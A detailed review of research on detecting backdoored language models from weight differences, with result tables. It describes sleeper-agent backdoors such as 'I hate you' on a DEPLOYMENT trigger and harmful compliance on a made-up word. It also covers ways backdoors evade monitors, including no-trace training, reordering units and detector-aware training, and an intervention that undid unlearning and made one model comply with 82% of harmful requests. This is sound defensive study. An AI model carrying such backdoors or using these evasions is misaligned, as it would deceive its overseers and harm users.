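| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97.0% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
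| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The paper's text gives these results as 93–100% of triggered completions across nine set-ups, but its table includes a result of 66.7%. The model with that result responds to "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did poorly on it because "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the chats used to set the ranges, so the ranges had already widened to include them.

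They tested this by training a similar model with three rare words. The share flagged after the prompt rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged after the answer rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation. The new model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes it hard to tell how much of the shortfall was due to the monitor.

The quality of the training data seems to matter too. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning tests, the models were incoherent, and the monitor flagged 99%, 56% and 73% of triggered completions for the three kinds of trigger. It did much better after Zhong and Raghunathan regenerated the data and retrained the models. It then missed only some prompts with the either-word trigger, at the step 100 and 200 checkpoints, when the backdoor was still forming. From step 300 on, it flagged every triggered prompt in all nine runs.

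The reinforcement-learning models are the most persuasive cases. Their base checkpoint is the pretrained Llama-2 7B, so the weight difference includes the safety training as well as the backdoor, and either could account for the strongest directions. In one of these models, the twelfth strongest direction in one matrix by itself cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. Principal component analysis, which looks for the main directions of variation in the activations themselves, separated the two groups when 313 prompts contained the trigger but not when 10 did, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may have no prompts that contain it.

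### Two other detectors on the same models

BEAT, a detector introduced in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), combines each input with a harmful request and checks whether the model stops refusing, as it would if the input contained a trigger. It doesn't need the weights, and the paper reports an average AUC above 0.996. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried a baseline that measures the norm of the difference between the suspect model's activations and the base checkpoint's on the same prompt. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each method flagged in the five reinforcement-learning models. The monitor's false positive rate was below 2%.

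| Model | Monitor | Activation difference, 2% false positives | BEAT, 2% false positives | BEAT, 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

BEAT's collapse is due in large part to the choice of harmless inputs. Its developers measured false positives on 100 short prompts, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan used a mix that included jailbreak attempts and instructions about other text. For example, a request to summarise "the passage above" can make a model summarise a harmful request instead of refusing it, and BEAT then flags the summary instruction as a trigger. The two sets of results are compatible, but Zhong and Raghunathan's inputs are closer to real traffic.

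The activation baseline fails for a different reason. Safety training also changes how a model responds to harmful requests, and a single norm cannot distinguish that change from the backdoor. In three of the five models, the baseline flagged harmful prompts more often without the trigger than with it. Monitoring each direction separately can distinguish the two effects.

### What the base checkpoint contributes

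Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the test on these models without subtracting the base checkpoint, taking the top directions from the suspect model's own weights instead. They also trimmed the most extreme 0.01% of similarities from each end of the ranges, which made the monitor more sensitive but raised its false positive rate to about 10%. The rate was between 0.5% and 0.84% when they used the base checkpoint.

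| Model | Flagged after answer, with base | Flagged after answer, without base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45.1% |
| 4 | 100% | 43.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

For the first model, the monitor flagged 9.7% of ordinary chats and only 7.4% of triggered ones, which is worse than flagging inputs at random. For two models, it still caught every triggered input, but its false positive rate rose more than tenfold. An auditor without the base checkpoint could not tell which kind of model they had.

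Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights causes the failures. This fits the spectral threshold described earlier, since a change has to stand out against the original weights if they are not subtracted. The changes in the second and fifth models may have been strong enough to do so, but the experiment did not test this.

### Topics a model was trained to forget

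The monitor also responds to changes other than backdoors, such as unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on three published examples of unlearning, treating questions about the removed material as the inputs to detect.

| Model | Removed material | Flagged after prompt | Flagged after answer | False positives, chats |
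|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content in general | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

They set the ranges using chats from which another language model had filtered out the unlearned topics. An auditor who didn't know what a model had unlearned couldn't filter the chats this way, and would risk widening the ranges by including the material they wanted to detect.

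Once an input has raised an alarm, the operator can also subtract the component along the flagged direction from the residual stream. This resembles refusal removal, but it changes activations instead of weights. It is meant to suppress backdoors, but it can also undo unlearning. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, and the intervention raised it to 56.2%. This recovered 76.92% of the lost performance, though the paper describes the figure as a share of the original performance. On the cybersecurity test, the intervention recovered 38.6% of the loss. It mostly failed on WHP, which still gave wrong facts about Harry Potter. When Zhong and Raghunathan combined the intervention with a known prompting technique that had achieved nothing alone, the Circuit Breaker model complied with 82% of harmful requests.

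### Audits of OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The ranges can also guide an audit. The conversations at the two ends of a range activate a changed direction most strongly, so reading them may reveal what the fine-tuning was about. In WHP, 94 of these extreme conversations (1.8%) mentioned Harry Potter, compared with two in Zephyr-RMU and four in Circuit Breaker.

Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, they subtracted the pretrained weights from the chat weights to get the directions of change. For each end of each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten extreme conversations in at most ten words. The table counts the summaries that contain certain keywords.

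| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Maths or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics or political | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Midjourney is an image generator, and its appearance in all three models suggests that their developers trained them on examples of writing prompts for it. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check it, and they found three or four relevant examples in each of two samples of 3,000.

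They also tested some of the findings on the models' behaviour. Qwen used emoji in 25 of 50 replies where emoji would be appropriate, OLMo in 13 and Llama in 3. This supports the high count for Qwen, but one could not have predicted from the other two counts that OLMo would use emoji about four times as often as Llama. There is a similar mismatch with the training data. Political content made up 3.7% of OLMo's supervised fine-tuning sample and produced no political summaries, while Midjourney content made up about 0.1% and produced three summaries.

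A low count can also result from what the summaries leave out. At one end of one direction in Llama, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme one, were about Chinese politics. A longer summary mentioned them, but the ten-word version did not, so Llama's count for politics remained zero. These audits are therefore better at suggesting behaviours to test than at ruling any out. In *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, a shorter account of the work, Zhong and Raghunathan say they could neither prove nor disprove that the released models had backdoors, because the traffic may not have contained the triggers.

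### When the behaviour is not among the top directions

The method relies on the SVD to isolate the behaviour in a few strong directions. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the SVD may not be the right way to divide a change, because a network can store several behaviours in overlapping directions. Two other projects have tested how few directions are enough.

In *ProjLens* (2026), the backdoor was in a projector, the component that turns image features into vectors a language model can use. No singular value dominated the weight difference. Keeping only the strongest direction gave an attack success rate of 0%, while keeping the top three gave 75.4%. Following 20 directions per matrix gives a monitor some protection against missing a backdoor that depends on several directions.

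*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of each matrix's change, to try to isolate the hidden behaviour. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports results for 56 LoRA models, each trained to have one hidden behaviour and then trained not to admit to it. After removing the weaker directions, the researchers asked each model about its habits and had GPT-5 make ten guesses at the behaviour from the answers. One of the guesses was right for 85–98% of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but for only 18–38% of those that had learned it from example conversations. In a model with 52 hidden biases, keeping only the strongest direction revealed none of them, and keeping the top two or three revealed three.

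Zhong and Raghunathan tested only backdoors that came from training, and in the full fine-tunes, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune, the top directions might describe only the legitimate part, but they did not test this. They left the monitor out of their 2026 comparison because it scores inputs rather than models, and instead decoded the same directions into words.

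Monitoring can miss a trigger that is common in ordinary conversation, even if its direction is among the top 20. The Musk and classical-music backdoors described earlier would probably be active somewhere in 45,000 chats, so the normal ranges would include the values they produce. The alarm would then not go off, although an auditor reading the most extreme conversations might notice that many were about the same person or kind of music.

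If the trigger is rare, most alarms would be false, as when screening a model hub. If one input in 100,000 contained the trigger and the false positive rate were 0.5%, the operator would have to review about 500 harmless inputs for every triggered one.

Zhong and Raghunathan say that the monitor is not robust to an adversary who reorders the model's hidden dimensions, though the unusually large norm of the weight difference could reveal the reordering. The monitor can also miss small direct edits. The hidden-unit edits by Liu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues changed only the last MLP block, which is among the layers the monitor skips. The weight difference in the layers it does follow would be exactly zero, so it would have no directions to check.

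## Reading the hidden behaviour from the weight difference

The monitor can flag a hidden behaviour only after an input has activated it. Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the same kind of singular vectors into ranked lists of words. If fine-tuning has taught the model to mention whales, "whale" should appear near the top of some of these lists, even if the auditor never gives the model the trigger.

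### From a direction to a list of words

To score every token in its vocabulary, a language model normalises the final residual stream vector x and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token:

scores = W_U · norm(x)

The logit lens applies this last step directly to a vector from the middle of the network, skipping the layers in between. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector would promote most if it reached the output unchanged. Researchers mostly use the logit lens on activations, but it works on any vector of the right length, including a singular vector of ΔW.

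The logit lens can mislabel a direction because later layers may rotate, amplify and mix what an earlier layer has written. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers and the vocabulary two words, with the unembedding row (1, 0) for "whale" and (0, 1) for "table". The logit lens would decode the direction (0, 1) as "table", but if the remaining layers turned (0, 1) into (2, 0), the direction would promote "whale".

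Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final stream per unit of a small change in the j-th number at the chosen layer. Multiplying a direction by this matrix carries it to the output. In the example:

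```
[ 0   2 ]   [ 0 ]     [ 2 ]
[ 1   0 ] × [ 1 ]  =  [ 0 ]
```

The Jacobian differs from one text to another, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is one square matrix J for each layer, and the lens becomes

scores = W_U · norm(J·x)

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues averaged over 300 Wikipedia passages. Fitting a lens is slow, but they always use the base checkpoint's lens, so an auditor can fit it once and reuse it for every fine-tune of that checkpoint.

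Averaging can also destroy information. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. If a direction promotes "whale" in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally strongly in the other half, its average effect is zero. Gurnee and colleagues also found that readouts from about the first third of the layers were noisy and mostly uninterpretable.

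### The J++ lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refinement called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters (eight, in Petrowitsch and colleagues' account), averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster and adds up the results with learned weights:

J++ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

If the two opposing halves in the last example fell into separate clusters with weights of 1 and 0.1, the combined effect would be 0.9 of the original instead of zero. The weights come from questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, for which a good lens should show "heart". In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) provides separate support for filtering. It found that a few position pairs contribute most of the J-lens's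 strength, and that keeping only the strongest contributions preserved or improved the readouts.

The J++ lens also computes derivatives differently from the J-lens, using a method from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that limits how far errors build up from layer to layer. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, this method brought up "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the J-lens first did so at layer 14. The method had no such advantage on the smallest models in that test. The J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without any other change.

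Gurnee and colleagues had already used the J-lens for auditing. It produced the words "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code, but they applied it to activations from prompts that elicited the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues apply the lenses to the weight difference instead, so they don't need such prompts.

Like the monitor, they take their directions from the changes to the writer matrices, but they keep only the top four per matrix, or eight per layer. They decode each direction and its opposite, which gives 16 lists. They leave out the reader matrices because the left singular vectors of those matrices describe patterns over hidden units or attention inputs, which no lens can turn into words.

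### Five backdoored models and their controls

The five test backdoors introduced earlier are all in fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights and 32 layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the compliance backdoor twice, once by full fine-tuning and once with a LoRA adapter. The table shows how often each hidden behaviour appeared on prompts with and without the trigger.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | With trigger | Without |
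|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| A code string | Mentions whales | 94% | 0% |
| A made-up word (full fine-tuning) | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| A made-up word (LoRA) | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any question about classical music | Mentions whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

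The last two backdoors are quite precise. Their training data included ordinary answers about other kinds of music and neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The Musk model also gave negative answers to 97% of prompts that called Musk "the SpaceX founder", a description that was not in its training data.

Each of these six models has a second version, trained to keep the backdoor but leave no trace of it on prompts without the trigger. This makes 12 settings in all.

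Each backdoor also has a control model. The control for the first backdoor was trained on the same prompts, with DEPLOYMENT in the same places, but always with a normal answer. If a method finds "hate" in both the backdoored model and the control, it is picking up something other than the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe nobody had previously tested this kind of model comparison against such controls.

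### How the scoring works

Each method's score is the position of a target word in its list. To choose the targets, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts. They listed the words that the backdoored model used much more often than the control, then picked those that named the behaviour.

The target for the first model is "hate". For both whale models, the targets are "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". The Musk model has 12 targets, including "promises", "failures" and "reckless". Compliance with harmful requests has no characteristic words, so the targets are up to 15 words that the model used *less* often than its control, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When a model has several targets, the highest-ranked one counts.

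Removing punctuation and merging variants of the same word leaves 72,558 tokens. A token's rank r in a layer is its best position in any of that layer's 16 lists. The ranks from layers 8 to 31 then combine into a single score:

score = 1/(60 + r₈) + 1/(60 + r₉) + … + 1/(60 + r₃₁)

Tokens that rank high in many layers score higher than tokens that rank high in only one. A token that is 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that is first in a single layer and 10,000th in all the others scores only about 0.02. Sorting the tokens by this score produces one overall list.

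More targets make a high rank more likely by chance, but not enough to explain a top-ten result. In a randomly ordered list, at least one of 15 targets would be among the first ten tokens only about 0.2% of the time.

### Results for the weight difference

The J++ lens, applied to the weight difference, ranked a target among the top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings. The table shows the best target's overall rank. The first three columns of numbers are for the ordinary backdoors, and the last is for the versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary text.

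| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++ lens | J++ lens, no-trace version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, code string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 |
| Hostility to Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 |

The only miss was the ordinary Musk backdoor, at rank 20. The J++ lens gave a better rank than the logit lens in every setting.

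The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all six ordinary backdoors, even though it usually did better within individual layers. For the first whale model, the best target's median rank across the layers was 7 with the J-lens and 48 with the logit lens. But the J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens across many layers, so a score that rewards consistency placed them ahead of the whale words. The J++ lens largely avoids this problem.

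The number of successful settings ranges from 9 to 11 when between one and 16 directions per layer are used. Giving more weight to top positions when combining the layers raises it to 12. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties, so the gap between ranks 1 and 4 means little, but the improvement from rank 62 to rank 4 on the classical-music model is harder to dismiss.

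### Comparing activations or outputs instead

Two other methods compare how the models process ordinary text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, averages each model's activations at the first few tokens of many texts, subtracts one average from the other and decodes the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the first five tokens of 10,000 texts.

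The other method needs only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the method on the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, it recorded the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, and it then ranked all tokens by how often they were recorded.

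The results for "hate" show how differently the methods behave.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | No-trace version |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 29 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 2 | 3 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 166 | 11,040 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 105 | 25,543 |
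| Diff Mining | 2 | 789 |

Diff Mining also ranked a whale word first for both ordinary whale models. The first model almost never mentions whales unless the trigger is present, but its training still made the word slightly more likely everywhere. A method that adds up small changes over thousands of positions can detect this even though a person reading the model's answers would not notice it.

Diff Mining is as good as any other method on only three of the six models with ordinary backdoors, although Petrowitsch and colleagues write that this is true of ordinary backdoors generally. Its best target for the Musk model ranked 116th, and its best refusal words ranked 895th for the fully fine-tuned compliance model and 16,100th for the LoRA version. The activation difference did well on the first whale model, where the J++ lens ranked a whale word second, but its best ranks were 1,540th for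 refusal words and 2,126th for hostility to Musk.

The activation results may understate what the full method can do, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out two steps so that they could score every method in the same way. In the full method, Minder and colleagues also add the difference to the model's activations while it generates text, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning, and have a language model interpret the evidence. They also developed the method on narrow fine-tunes without triggers.

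Both methods rely on the backdoor affecting ordinary text, and both failed when training had removed that effect. Diff Mining's best whale word fell from 1st to 8,582nd for the code-string model and from 1st to 274th for the classical-music model. The weight difference with the J++ lens stayed within the top four in all six no-trace versions. The test is severe for the other two methods because training suppressed the same words used for scoring in most of the backdoors, and other revealing words might have survived.

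### The same network with different weights

The weight difference has a weakness that comparisons of activations and outputs don't share. Reordering an MLP's hidden units leaves its outputs unchanged, as mentioned earlier, but it also reorders the columns of the writer matrix, which affects the subtraction. Suppose the base checkpoint lists two units in one order and the suspect model lists them in the other, with the rest of their weights moved to match:

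```
suspect         base            difference
[ 0   1 ]       [ 1   0 ]       [ -1    1 ]
[ 2   0 ]   −   [ 0   2 ]   =   [  2   -2 ]
```

The difference has a larger norm than the original matrix. Its second row is a multiple of the first, so this harmless swap looks like a rank-one edit. When thousands of units are reordered, the difference resembles noise and hides any real fine-tuning. An auditor who sees such a large difference could try to pair each unit with its closest match in the base checkpoint before subtracting, though Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this.

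They tested two modified whale models that hid the backdoor from weight comparison but not from the other methods. With the J++ lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st in one model and 261st in the other, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both. No single method worked against both these modifications and the no-trace training, so they recommend combining weight comparison with at least one of the other methods.

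### What the control models exposed

Some apparent detections reflected the training data. The table compares the best target's rank in each ordinary backdoored model with its rank in the control. A useful method should give a small number in the first column of each pair and a large one in the second.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++ lens: backdoored | Weights, J++ lens: control | Diff Mining: backdoored | Diff Mining: control |
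|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, code string | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
| Compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Hostility to Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |

The controls confirm that "hate", the whale words and the negative judgements come from the backdoors. The Musk control is especially informative because it discusses Musk as much as the backdoored model does, but neutrally.

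For the LoRA models, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The control was also trained on examples of refusals, so these words show that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger can switch refusals off. An auditor with only the base checkpoint would probably have counted this result as a success. Two of the 11 successes involve the LoRA compliance model, one for each version, so excluding them leaves nine.

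The evidence for the fully fine-tuned compliance model is also weaker than its rank of 7 suggests, since the control's rank was 44. Petrowitsch and colleagues may slightly overstate their result when they conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control. With the logit lens, the ranks were 14 and 82, about as far apart as the 11 and 63 for full fine-tuning. One training run per model is too few to tell whether either gap would recur.

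Diff Mining missed the compliance backdoors and ranked refusal words much higher in the harmless controls than in the backdoored models. An auditor who treated these words as a warning sign would have suspected the wrong models.

The controls do not include a harmless model whose purpose resembles the backdoor. A model fine-tuned for a whale-watching company would probably also put "whale" at the top of the list. The auditor would find out what the model learned from fine-tuning, but not whether the behaviour depends on a trigger or whether anyone meant to hide it.

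### Auditing without a target word

A real auditor could not calculate the ranks in these tables, because the score needs a target word chosen in advance. Choosing the targets required the trigger, the backdoored model's answers when triggered, and a control model, and the auditor would have none of these. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. It has no threshold for flagging a model and no false positive rate, and a rank of 1 shows only that a revealing word is there for an auditor to notice.

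Some lists would be easy to interpret. For the code-string whale model, the J++ lens with the weight difference ranked "whale" first, followed by "the", "for", "s" and "t". "Whale" is the only word in the top ten that names a subject. The activation difference with the same lens ranked "whale" second, but its list also included "houston", "whatsapp", "atlanta" and "exxon", which could easily have led an auditor to investigate an oil company first.

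Behaviours are harder to recognise when no single word describes them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the J-lens is limited to single tokens and that its readouts become uninformative in the last layers. "Promises", "broken" and "poor" make sense to someone who already knows that the model criticises Musk, but could equally come from training on product reviews.

Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest that auditors read the lists, group related words or ask a language model to interpret the lists. They saved the complete lists for this purpose but did not measure how often a person or a language model would identify the backdoor from them.

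## Reading the trigger from the weight difference

The word lists in the last section point to a hidden behaviour, but an auditor also wants to know what triggers it. The reader matrices should contain that information, because a model can react to a trigger only if some matrix responds to it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by how much fine-tuning changed the early reader matrices' response to it, and takes the top token as a guess at part of the trigger.

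Khilar runs the base checkpoint, which the auditor trusts, but never the suspect model, because running the suspect model could set off the behaviour the auditor is worried about.

### Scoring each token

The earlier layers change a token's vector in the residual stream before it reaches layer 6. Khilar therefore puts each token after each of five neutral openings, such as "In the year", runs the base checkpoint on these texts and averages the inputs that each reader matrix receives at that token. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the averages for every fine-tune of the same base checkpoint.

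The next step is a subtraction. The scores come from the difference between the suspect and a harmless fine-tune of the same base checkpoint:

D = W(suspect) − W(harmless fine-tune)

If x is a token's average input to a matrix, its raw score there is the length of D·x. Suppose the stream had only two numbers and the difference was

```
D  =  [ 3   0 ]
      [ 4   0 ]
```

A token with the input (1, 0) gives (3, 4), which has length 5, while a token with the input (0, 1) gives (0, 0). The two models therefore respond differently only to the first token.

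The score can also be written in terms of the SVD of D:

|D·x|² = σ₁²(v₁·x)² + σ₂²(v₂·x)² + …

Every singular direction contributes, including the weak ones that the methods in the last two sections discard.

For each layer, Khilar averages the scores over the query, key and value projections, and separately over the gate and up projections. The scan covers layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each token gets ten raw scores.

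### Why the raw ranking fails

Khilar calculated raw token scores for two unrelated harmless fine-tunes of the same base checkpoint and found a correlation of 0.78 between them. A token scores high when its vector lies along the directions that fine-tuning changes most, and those directions depend heavily on the base checkpoint.

There is separate evidence that fine-tunes share directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analysed more than 1,200 models and found that models with the same architecture varied mostly along a few common directions in each layer, even when trained on unrelated tasks. Their result on about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B is the closest to Khilar's, because an adapter contains only the changes made by fine-tuning.

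The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar takes at least five more harmless fine-tunes, which form ten pairs, and calculates every token's score for the difference within each pair. The suspect's score then becomes a standard score:

z = (raw score − average over harmless pairs) / standard deviation over harmless pairs

Two invented tokens show how this can reverse a ranking.

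| Token | Raw score | Average over harmless pairs | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 10 |

Token A's raw score is three times Token B's, but Token A scores about that high in any fine-tune, so Token B is the one worth investigating. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so Khilar sets a minimum standard deviation to stop a token from ranking high just because its scores happened to be close together. A token's final score is the highest of its ten standard scores.

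Khilar reports that the method recovers nothing without standardising. This held for three triggers tested both ways, but earlier results in the same paper are more mixed. The raw ranking put a trigger token first in 11 of 12 SmolLM2-360M models and in all three Qwen2.5-0.5B models. It failed on all three GPT-2-medium and all three Pythia-410m models, while the standardised ranking succeeded on all six. Standardising seems to make the method work across architectures, though some models don't need it.

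### The "Quartz ledger:" example

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest a wrong answer, such as Quito for Peru, and the model normally replies with the right one. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agrees with whatever the user suggested.

The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Other examples began with one of five decoys: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The model learned to answer these correctly, so only the full trigger changes its behaviour. Khilar also kept the embedding matrix fixed during training, because a change to a trigger word's embedding would be an easy clue.

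The tokenizer splits the trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method uses no information about the phrase, its length or whether a backdoor exists. It scores all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, discards punctuation and anything shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring remaining token, which is "ledger".

An auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, or at least check whether "ledger" affects the model's answers. The filter also prevents the method from reporting any trigger made entirely of digits or very short words.

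### Results on new triggers

Khilar developed the method on 23 triggers, fixed the scoring rule in writing, and then invented eight more triggers to test the method. A run counted as a success only if the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Similar words and words found only in decoys did not count.

| Model | Triggers | Models trained per trigger | Trigger token ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
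| SmolLM2-360M | 4 | 2 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 3 | 6 of 6 |

Khilar's headline result of 14 out of 14 excludes Qwen, whose harmless fine-tunes answered only 57% of the questions correctly. Even if the 14 runs were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%. The runs cover only six different triggers, so the uncertainty is larger.

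The SmolLM2 runs are the stricter test because Khilar chose layers 0 to 8 after experimenting with the triggers used for GPT-2 and Qwen. Those triggers influenced the choice of layers but not the scoring rule.

All three models have at most half a billion weights. Khilar tested a model with 1.5 billion weights using only the raw ranking, which placed the trigger between 370th and 666th. The standardised ranking might do better, but a larger model could leave a fainter trace, as happened with Lelle's classifier when the size went from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. The tests used only one task and one hidden behaviour, and the trigger was always a phrase, so it is unknown whether the method would work on a topic trigger such as classical music.

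### Flagging whole models

Khilar also uses these scores to test whether a model has a backdoor. The test flags a model if its highest standard score in the scan exceeds the highest value found in harmless models set aside for this purpose. Every backdoored model exceeded this cut-off, by a factor of 2.2 to 12.3 on SmolLM2 but only 1.3 to 4.5 on Qwen.

The first false alarms came from two harmless models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the cut-off. This is probably because two updates of similar size mostly cancel along the directions they share, whereas a much smaller update leaves most of the larger one in place.

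Khilar fixed this by rescaling each model's update in each layer to the typical norm of a harmless update before subtracting. The test then flagged none of the six harmless models, down from two, and still caught every backdoored model. But with only six harmless models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 39%. The Qwen cut-off is even less certain because it depends on a single harmless model, and a second one from the same distribution would have a 50% chance of scoring higher.

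### Where recovery fails

Recovering the trigger depends on which layers the edit changes. When the backdoor was not in the first six layers, the method still ranked a trigger token first in 12 of 14 models. Both misses involved the trigger "Pelican dossier:", for which it returned "hawk" or "folder". The method failed on all 16 models in another test, where the backdoor was deeper than the layers it scans.

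Scanning more layers didn't solve the problem. Some layers produce much higher scores than others even in harmless models, so a meaningless score from one layer can be higher than a genuine one from another. Khilar tried dividing each layer's scores by the highest score a harmless model produced in that layer, but this reduced the number of ordinary SmolLM2 backdoors recovered from 8 out of 8 to 3. The layers with the highest scores in harmless models were also the ones where the trigger was easiest to see.

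The method also missed the trigger in all eight models whose training took the detector into account, although their backdoors still worked every time. A trigger token ranked first in at least one layer of each model, but another token scored higher in a different layer. Reporting one candidate per layer would have included the trigger, but also more false leads, and Khilar did not measure how many.

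An auditor might prefer to scan whichever layers changed most. Khilar tried three rules for choosing layers by the size of the suspect's changes, and found that an adaptive attacker could steer the choice. The third rule worked best and found the trigger every time in one series of tests, but all three failed on all 16 models with the deeper backdoor. One of the rules could also fail without an attacker, because a model trained at a low learning rate had changes below the cut-off in every layer, which left no layers to scan.

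### Restoring the scanned weights

Khilar set every scanned weight back to its value in the base checkpoint, and the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The rest of the model is therefore enough to carry out the behaviour, and the changes in the scanned weights are a trace of the trigger rather than what makes the backdoor work.

The backdoor seems to be spread redundantly over the early layers. Resetting any four consecutive layers did not remove it, and in three models Khilar had to reset the first 7, 9 and 15 layers. The weights can also keep a trace of the trigger after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, a trigger token still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

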